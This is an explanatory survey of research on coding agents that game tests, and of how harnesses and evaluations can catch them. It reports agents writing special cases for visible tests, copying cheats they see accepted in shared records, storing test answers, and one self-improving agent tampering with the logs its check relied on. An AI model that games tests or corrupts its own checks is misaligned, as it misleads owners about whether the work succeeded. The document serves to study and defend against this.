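A successful cheat can affect later work if it stays in a record that other agents read. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid gave the agents programming problems from ImpossibleBench and explicitly forbade them to write special cases for the tests. Agents could instead give up and report a faulty test.

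In the main team experiment, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The harness labelled each submission accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed. Because one of those tests was wrong, the harness accepted cheats and rejected correct code. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

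A third of the team agents also cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

#### What a rejection does

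Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labelled rejected, and 34% of these agents still cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

A harness should therefore leave rejected code out of its rejection notes, because the next session could learn from it how to pass. Vaid recommends accepting a submission only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops later sessions from copying them, but an owner loses little by moving them to a log that agents can't read.

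The effect carried over to new problems within the same conversation. When the second problem started with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Roth and colleagues also found that agents that had cheated once nearly always cheated again while they remembered the earlier games. Starting a new session after detecting a cheat may therefore be safer than giving a warning in the old one.

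#### Two hundred runs without copying

In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) looked for the same effect in an ordinary repository and didn't find it. The project was a small checkout library with contradictory sales tax tests. In some versions, the code already contained a special case written to pass a test, with a comment saying someone had approved it. Mawer ran Claude Code 200 times with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and no agent added a special case of its own.

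The choice of models is enough to explain the difference. Most of Vaid's agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs when Vaid gave it the same accepted cheats. Ozer and Nti also found no cheating by Sonnet 5.5. Mawer tested no OpenAI models, so Mawer's experiment can't show whether an approved special case in a repository would spread among them.

The kind of example may matter too. Vaid's agents saw working code for the same problem and a rule that passing code would be accepted, while Mawer's saw an old special case for a different input. Mawer argues that the acceptance rule drives the copying. That fits Vaid's results for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the rule and didn't cheat.

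Not every Claude model resists cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Vaid, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In the paper's experiment with a shared memory, five smaller open models copied cheats in at most about 6% of cases. A low copying rate can mean that a model follows the rules or that it can't make the cheat work.

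In 80 runs, Mawer's agents worked on code that contained the old special case, and none of them removed it. An agent that doesn't copy a cheat may still build on it, so an owner who finds a cheat has to ask for its removal and then rerun the tests.

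## What an intact check can miss

Suppose the shop's tests run in a separate container, the agent can't read or change them, and they all pass. The discount feature can still be wrong, because the tests cover only a few orders and the owner wants correct prices on every order.

### When a higher score means worse work

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when an agent can safely optimise a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that measures what the owner wants. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so two ways of building the discount feature count as two policies.

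A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected score never lowers the expected true score. In symbols, let J(π) be the expected score of policy π. The proxy is unhackable if the available policies include no pair π and π′ for which:

```text
J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π)   and   J_true(π′) < J_true(π)
```

In a hypothetical example, the shop has ten tests, and the true score is the share of real orders with the right price:

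| Policy | Tests passed (proxy) | Orders priced correctly (true) |
|---|---|---|
| A general discount calculation with a small rounding fault | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Special cases for the tested orders | 10 of 10 | 60% |

The version with special cases passes more of the ten tests than the general calculation but has a lower true score, so the tests are a hackable proxy. A harness that keeps whichever version passes more tests would replace the general calculation with the special cases.

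A proxy can leave something out without causing harm. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything omitted matters no more, in total, than any single thing included. Ten tests of a shop with thousands of possible orders fall far short of that condition.

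If an agent can follow any policy, including those that choose between actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the two rewards use different weights, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one score and lower the other.

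Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. But an owner can't learn from the theorem whether a particular test suite is one of them.

The definition is also strict, since one bad pair makes a proxy hackable even if no agent would make that switch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than a baseline policy. For the shop, the baseline could be an ordinary developer's version of the discount feature.

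### Visible and hidden tests on long jobs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests can mislead on long coding jobs. The researchers gave agents 30 programs to build from scratch. The reference versions range from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel.

The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combine those features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may do all three in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and the reference programs pass both sets. The measure is a simple difference:

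```text
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed
```

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the job. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

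Length is only a rough predictor, with an R² of 0.21. Part of the growth may also come from less testing relative to the amount of code, since the long programs had about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 compared with 53.

The newest models in the study included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies Zhao and colleagues tried. Current models may do better.

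SWE-CoWork, a newer benchmark that measured something else, also showed a large difference between passing tests and finishing the job. Agents had to collect requirements from simulated colleagues at a software company. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

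#### What the gap contains

Four programs from SpecBench show how different the causes can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stored the answers to visible tests | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database whose features worked only separately | 100% | 35% |
| Carlini's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

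The first two rows show the switch from the shop example in a real case. The search had already produced a genuine compiler, but it selected the one with stored answers because that one passed more visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Agents more often built features that each worked alone but couldn't share information, like those of the database. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", but much of it is ordinary incomplete work that the visible tests didn't detect. The program is broken either way, but telling an agent not to cheat is unlikely to fix problems like the database's.

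Carlini's compiler failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests, mostly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The agents had developed it against a large suite that contained only valid programs. About half of the held-out tests came from that suite, so the 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how good the compiler is.

#### More attempts don't close the gap

Longer searches didn't reliably reduce the gap between apparent and real success, and sometimes increased it. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to speed up 43 small programs that run on GPUs. In 73.8% of cases, the agent made the program faster in isolation without speeding up the training of a model that used it. The gap grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

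They also had the agents review their own history for signs of gaming. This lowered the rate of gaming by 17 to 19 points in the best settings, but it had no effect in others and sometimes raised the rate on a second set of tasks. Self-review therefore doesn't reliably make up for a weak test.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code can also pass its tests and still be unwelcome in a project. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also consider whether others will be able to read and extend the code.

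METR's newest study on this is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people and which from AI.

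The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the best a model could be expected to reach and scaled the models' results to match. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

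The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- It broke other code.
- It didn't fix the reported problem.

GPT-5's changes had more quality problems than those of the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests judged its changes and 8 minutes when maintainers did, although both figures depend on extrapolation.

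The study covers GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. Kinniment and colleagues have since found that models' abilities have improved rapidly, so these rates are probably out of date. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change. METR doesn't take the results as evidence of a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

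#### How much work remains

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) suggests that many of these faults are quick to repair. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed. The original jobs had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, so the agent's work could still save time if someone checked and finished it.

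FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition released in June, provides some evidence on newer models. More than 20 maintainers helped write its criteria. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Hyrax takes this to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6%, but the figure is weak evidence about easier changes.

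### Remedies and their limits

#### Held-out tests

Held-out tests can catch code that fits only the visible tests, but they have to cover the behavior that fails. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 programming tasks in existing video games and added the hidden tests only after the agent had finished. In 64 submissions, the code passed every test of a single copy of the game but failed tests of another player's copy. For instance, a hit might reduce a character's health on the server but not on the other player's screen.

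Showing the agent harder tests doesn't always improve its work. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

Held-out tests also stop being independent if the agent gets feedback from them. Suppose the harness has 20 hidden tests and tells the agent only how many passed. The agent changes how the shop rounds sales tax, and the count rises from 17 to 18. It now knows that one of the tests depends on rounding, and which way of rounding passes. Over hundreds of submissions, it can keep every change that raises the count, just as it would with visible tests.

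A pass-or-fail verdict alone reveals at most one bit of information, but ten verdicts can still distinguish between 1,024 possibilities. Choosing the version with the best hidden score also favours lucky results and makes the tests less reliable with repeated use, as in a keep-or-revert loop, even if the agent never sees the scores.

The owner can slow this down by running the hidden tests rarely and keeping a separate set for testing the final version. The owner can also move hidden tests that have guided many decisions into the visible suite, but someone then has to write new hidden ones.

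#### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing checks the tests. A program makes a small deliberate error, called a mutant, in working code and runs the test suite. If every test still passes, the suite has missed the error.

In the shop, a mutant might replace "10% off" with "$5 off". A $50 order costs $45 either way, so a suite that tests only that amount will pass. Adding an $80 order, which should cost $72, exposes the mistake. It would also catch code written just for the $50 order.

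La and colleagues used deliberate faults to find which errors only a test of the full running game would catch. They also describe SWE-ABS, a project that used this method to strengthen a coding benchmark's tests and found solutions that had wrongly passed.

Mutation testing can be slow. If the shop's suite takes three minutes, 200 mutants need ten hours on one machine. Some mutants don't change the program's behaviour at all, so no test could catch them, and someone may have to sort these out by hand. Mutation testing is also poor at revealing missing features, because it only alters existing code. Carlini's compiler, for example, lacked code for rejecting many invalid programs.

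#### Checks based on what users do

The developer Kenny (2026) points out in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* that tests protect only what their writers already know about. Kenny's harness therefore also uses a small collection of requests that a person wrote or approved. A separate program sends each request through the same interface a user would have, then records both the visible result and any lasting effects, because a screen can look complete while storing nothing.

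When a request fails, the agent works on the largest gap and adds a fixed test for the repaired behaviour. If the database was down or the wrong version of the code was running, the harness records no score, so the agent doesn't try to repair a fault that isn't there.

Such checks are slower and noisier than ordinary tests, and they cover only the kinds of requests someone thought to include. Simulated users, like those of Park and Choi, are cheaper than real users but only as informative as the simulator.

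#### Periodic human review

A person can notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for, such as a discount message that customers will misunderstand. But review takes time, and *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes it as the next bottleneck now that agents produce code quickly. The owner could review a random sample of changes and any unusually large improvements, since a gamed test often looks like a great success.

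Reviewers are also inconsistent. METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Reviewers miss problems too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes after projects had merged them and compared them with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. Agents may have worked on different kinds of job, so the figure doesn't isolate a failure of review, but some approved changes still needed fixing.

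#### Replacing a worn-out criterion

Sometimes the owner has to replace the check. A warning sign is that every new version scores close to the maximum while users or reviewers see no improvement. For example, according to the software company Tessl, OpenAI argued in February 2026 that problems with the SWE-bench Verified benchmark limited its use for measuring progress among the best models.

Changing the criterion makes old and new scores hard to compare, so the owner should also run the new check on an earlier version of the code. In Kenny's harness, only a person can change the main measure, though the agent may add a test for a failure it has seen.

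### When a narrow check is enough

Narrow checks take few resources to run and give the same result each time if the code and its environment don't change. They are also good at ruling out bad work. When METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that a failed test is more conclusive than a passed one.

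For some jobs, a narrow check captures nearly everything the owner wants. Park and Choi's judge stopped accepting useless changes once the files alone were enough to determine whether each requirement was met. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, provided the formal statement has the intended meaning.

Exact translation of a program is another good case. Suppose the owner wants to move the shop's checkout code to a different programming language without changing what it does. The old program gives the right answer for any order, so the harness can generate a million orders overnight, run both versions and compare every total. An agent would struggle to pass this check by storing answers, because the harness hasn't generated the orders yet.

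The orders need to include mistakes such as expired codes and negative quantities, or the new program could have the same weakness as Carlini's compiler. The comparison also won't show whether the new code is readable, so a person should read it before the shop adopts it. But that person won't have to check thousands of totals by hand, and the harness can repeat the comparison after every later change.

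## Letting agents revise the harness

Harnesses become outdated in much the same way as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets, but Anthropic calls them "dead weight" for Opus 4.5. An owner who had permanently frozen that harness would still be running them.

The first version of Managed Agents was built on the less obvious assumption that the agent's files would always be in the same container as the harness. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. A single container had also suited earlier models, which couldn't manage several environments at once, but it limited later models that could.

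Anthropic's solution was to keep the connections between the parts fixed and let engineers replace the parts. A new harness can take over from an old one as long as it reads the same log and calls the sandbox in the same way. But people still have to notice that a part is out of date, which means reading long records of runs and testing the harness with and without that part. Agents can read those records much faster than people and may think of improvements that people wouldn't.

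### Agentic Harness Engineering

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AHE, a system that revises a coding agent's harness while the model stays the same. They ran it on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

AHE uses three agents, all running GPT-5.4. The first attempts every task twice. The second reads the records of those attempts and reports why each task succeeded or failed. The third uses the reports to edit the harness, and the next round begins. Ten rounds took about 32 hours.

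The editing agent can change seven kinds of component:

- the system prompt
- the descriptions of the tools
- the tools' code
- middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools
- skills, which are instructions for particular kinds of work
- the settings of any helper agents
- long-term memory

The agent can't write to the program that marks the tasks, the program that records the runs, the stored results, or the model's settings. Without these limits, it could have raised its score by disabling the marking or giving the model more time to reason.

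The agent also predicts which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break. After the next round, AHE compares the prediction with the results and undoes edits that didn't work. Each edit is a separate git commit, so AHE can remove one and keep the rest.

The starting harness had a single tool, for running shell commands, and succeeded in 69.7% of attempts. The best revised version reached 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness, though Codex did slightly better on the 30 hardest tasks.

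A rise of 7.3 points is about 13 more successes in 178 attempts. AHE also picked its highest-scoring version using the same tasks it had studied, so some of the gain probably reflects lucky scores, as in a keep-or-revert loop.

#### What each edit contributed

Lin and colleagues added the main revised components to the starting harness one at a time:

| Harness | Success on all 89 tasks | Success on the 30 hardest |
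|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| Full revised harness | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory held only 12 lessons from earlier attempts, but on the hardest tasks it scored higher alone than the full harness did. The new system prompt, 79 lines of general advice, lowered the score. Lin and colleagues think several components were prompting the agent to make the same final checks, which used up turns on long tasks. AHE itself had therefore added some unhelpful parts to the harness within ten rounds, with no change of model.

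The agent was also much better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which ones it would break. It foresaw 51% of the fixes, about five times as many as random guessing would have, but only 11% of the regressions, about twice as many as guessing. An owner deciding whether to accept an edit therefore can't rely on the agent's list of risks and has to rerun the tests.

#### Other tasks and other models

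Lin and colleagues then tested the finished harness on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The agent completed two more repairs, raising its success rate from 75.2% to 75.6%, and used 12% fewer tokens.

The harness helped other models more. Three models from other developers gained 5.1 to 10.1 points over the starting harness. But these gains were on the same 89 tasks that AHE had studied, so they don't show that the harness helps with new work.

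A harness written by an agent can also go out of date. GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points when Lin and colleagues gave it more or less reasoning effort than it had used during the revisions. They attribute this to AHE having fitted its step and time limits to the original setting.

### Results on unseen tasks

In July 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues reported a stricter test of AHE in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They divided a corrected version of the same benchmark into 45 tasks for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average success rate on the final 34 was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. One model gained 1.2 points and another lost 1.4, both less than the value of a single attempt, about 1.5 points.

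They also gave other methods a similar budget, to find out whether the computing time would do more good elsewhere. These figures are averages over three models on all 89 tasks:

| Method | No tests available | Tests available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts in a row, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
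| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Revising the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Five separate attempts did so well when tests were available because the test results determined which attempt was kept. Without tests, the agent had to choose the best attempt itself. The shop's owner already has tests for the discount feature, so running the agent five times and keeping a version that passes is likely to help more than having it redesign the harness.

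The comparison is a little unfair to harness revision, because five attempts cost five times as much on every job, while a better harness would keep helping on later ones. Wang and colleagues also used a reduced form of AHE, with five rounds instead of ten and one attempt per task instead of two. They left out a step that collects ideas from public sources because it could import solutions already tuned to the benchmark. With only 34 test tasks, they could easily have missed a gain of a few points, but they found no sign of one.

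Other studies have found gains on unseen tasks. *Raven* (2026) describes experiments called HarnessBank, in which a revised harness raised Qwen3.6-27B's scores on all seven benchmarks, by up to 15.4 points. One possible reason is that weaker models have more to gain from a better harness, as AHE's results with other models suggest. But GPT-5.4 mini, the model that lost 1.4 points in the July study, was the weakest one in that study.

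The similarity between old and new tasks seems to matter more. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 revised a harness over four rounds, using three tasks that involved speeding up computer systems. The new harness helped with other tasks of that kind, even with a different model, but showed no clear benefit on unrelated ones. For the shop, an agent that studied a month of checkout repairs might improve the harness for the next checkout repair but not for a redesign of the home page.

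*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a similar drop when agents revised their own memories and skills. It also found that agents often produced updates that would have helped considerably on unseen tasks, but kept less useful ones. Better ways of testing and choosing updates might therefore help more than better ways of generating them.

#### Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) tested how well nine models could improve a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each had up to 48 hours and 20 rounds, and could measure its progress on 160 tasks. Huang and colleagues then scored each final harness on 448 other tasks.

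| Harness | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Revised by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best agents nearly matched the human engineers. They had the harder job, since each had to build one harness for everything, while the human score combines three specialised harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human-built harness on general tasks, but by only two tasks out of 64.

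The overall gain of 16.6 points is still a poor guide to what an owner could expect. The starting harness had no web search tool, so much of the improvement on search tasks came from adding one. Huang and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks on which a better harness makes a difference. An owner who already uses Claude Code has less room for improvement.

More rounds didn't always help, because many models found good designs early and then made changes that lowered their scores. Huang and colleagues scored each agent's last version, so a harness that kept the best earlier version might have done better. The agents also neglected some of the harder parts. For example, the verifier in GPT-5.6 Sol's harness accepted everything.

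A higher average could also hide a serious regression. When Qwen3.7-Max revised the harness for a different model, GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

The model calls in GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2 scored 43.5 overall for under $40. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the models mean little.

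#### Long games

Wang and colleagues did find that revising the harness worked very well in ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. The agent's score depends on how efficiently it finishes each level compared with people.

With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games. It averaged 59.3 when it could revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills, tools and hooks. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2 with the same freedom. One tool the agents wrote compared successive images of a game to find what had changed. On a set of simulation games that ran for 12 hours, Opus 4.8 gained only 6.4 points and GPT-5.4 gained 3.9.

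These agents adapted the harness to one game at a time, so the results don't contradict the failure to produce a generally better harness. A long job with unusual demands may be more like the games than like Terminal-Bench. The games also gave the agents frequent feedback that they hadn't written themselves. An agent revising its harness during an overnight job would need something similar, such as regular results from a protected test suite.

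### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of self-improving programs is older than language-model agents. Liang and colleagues' history of such systems describes the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for most practical software.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system kept a collection of coding agents, chose one to rewrite its own code, tested the result on programming tasks and added working versions to the collection. The underlying model stayed the same. Over many rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

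They also reported a run in which the system was supposed to stop an agent from claiming to have used tools that it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the records that the check relied on, without fixing the fault. AHE guards against this by keeping the programs that record and score the runs out of the agent's reach.

### Policies that need a proof

In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) of the University of Texas at Austin return to proof for a more modest purpose. Their harness, ext, lets an agent write policies for its own execution. Before ext loads a policy, a verifier has to prove that the policy obeys a set of rules. This design is modeled on eBPF, a part of Linux that lets people add small programs to the running kernel after a verifier has checked that they are safe.

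Wang and Akella want agents to control settings that products such as Claude Code and Codex decide in advance, including when to compact the context, how to summarise it and how much reasoning effort to use. In the shop, a fixed threshold might trigger compaction while the agent is halfway through tracing the sales tax bug. A hypothetical policy could avoid that:

```text
Fixed harness:   compact when the context window is 80% full

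Agent's policy:  compact after a feature passes its tests,
                 or at 90% full, whichever comes first

Owner's rules:   every policy must keep the owner's instructions
                 no policy may change the test log or the budget
```

In Wang and Akella's demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 built a server for a social network like Mastodon with a context limit of 100,000 tokens. Claude Code ends a session if the context fills up again right after compaction three times in a row. Wang and Akella present their comparison as evidence that the timing of compaction can therefore decide whether a build finishes. They ran each setup only once, though, so the comparison illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how much ext helps.

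The verifier in ext has to prove only that a policy obeys the rules, which is much easier than proving that a change would help, as the original Gödel machine had to do. A policy that passes can still be a bad one. It could keep every instruction, stay within the budget and still discard the agent's only note about the rounding bug, so the owner still has to measure the results. The rules protect only what someone thought to include, just as a Lean proof establishes only what is in the theorem statement.

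### New methods under the same acceptance rules

A system can also let agents change how they do and check their work, while keeping the rules for accepting a change fixed. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this within a single task. An actor agent does the work, and an evaluator agent opens and inspects the resulting files or applications. Both agents' instructions, skills and working checks can change, but the task's requirements, the agents' permissions and the acceptance rules stay the same.

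In one example, the agent had to prepare a budget spreadsheet. The evaluator's first checks covered only labels and column headings. A revised version read the expense and revenue figures, which made it possible to recalculate the totals.

A looser evaluator would make bad work look better, so the method doesn't automatically accept revisions to the evaluator. A separate reviewer with fixed instructions compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same work. It does this twice, swapping the order of the reports, and the new evaluator takes over only if it wins both times. A new version of the actor has to produce a fresh result that beats the existing one, also in both orders.

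On 600 workplace automation tasks, the method succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best competing method without outside feedback and 31.2% for choosing the best of six ordinary attempts. When the evaluator couldn't change, the method succeeded 35.4% of the time. Revising the evaluator may therefore have helped a little, but the difference is about as large as the normal variation between runs.

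A reference system that could see the benchmark's real scores while it worked reached 42.6%. Few agents have that access in practice, but the gap shows how much an agent can lose by relying on its own checks, even carefully reviewed ones. The shop's owner should still use a protected test program to determine whether the discount works, however the agent prepares for it.

Letting an agent rewrite its instructions can also make results worse if the original instructions were good. Liang and colleagues gave agents a short statement of values to guide their choices, and in most experiments the agents could not change it. Across six programming tasks, agents told to prefer bold changes did better than agents with no such statement, and agents told to be cautious did worse. When agents could revise the statements, the best-performing ones became less effective and the worst improved.

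### Three arrangements compared

| What stays fixed | What can improve | What the agent can corrupt | Who approves changes to the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole harness and the evaluator | The work product | The work product, for instance with code that games the tests | The owner, between runs |
| The evaluator, permissions and acceptance rules | The work product and the agent's instructions, tools, skills and memory | Also its own working methods, so one bad lesson can affect every later session | A test or verifier that the agent can't change, perhaps followed by the owner |
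| Nothing | All of these, and also the tests and the process for making changes | Everything, including the evidence that a change helped | In practice, the agent |

AHE, ext and *Verify by Doing* belong in the second row, although ext's verifier checks safety rather than success. No system described here fits the third row completely, since even the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on its creators' benchmark. Some later systems come closer. In Hyperagents, which Liang and colleagues describe, an agent can also edit the procedure that produces its next revision.

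The second arrangement works only if the fixed part is large enough. An agent that can write its own tools shouldn't be able to widen their permissions, so it must not be able to change the protected settings described earlier or the records that the evaluator reads. An agent can still game a fixed evaluator, because it can store a lesson about passing the visible tests as easily as one about writing good code.

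An owner who wants the benefits without letting the harness change during a run can have the agent propose revisions to a copy. After the run, the owner tests the old and new harnesses on past jobs that the agent hasn't seen, then reads the edits and the results before switching.

Finding enough jobs to compare two harnesses is difficult. Suppose the old harness succeeds 70% of the time and the new one 75%. If every attempt is independent, the owner needs about 1,250 attempts with each harness for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both harnesses the same jobs reduces the number needed, but a small shop is still unlikely to have enough.

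It can test for larger effects, though. Twenty varied jobs may be enough to reveal a collapse like the one in Qwen3.7-Max's general tasks, provided the owner checks each kind of job separately. They also give a reasonable estimate of the savings in time and tokens. For a part like the context reset, the owner mainly wants to know whether removing it saves time and tokens without obviously harming the results. The owner can run the same jobs again whenever the model changes.
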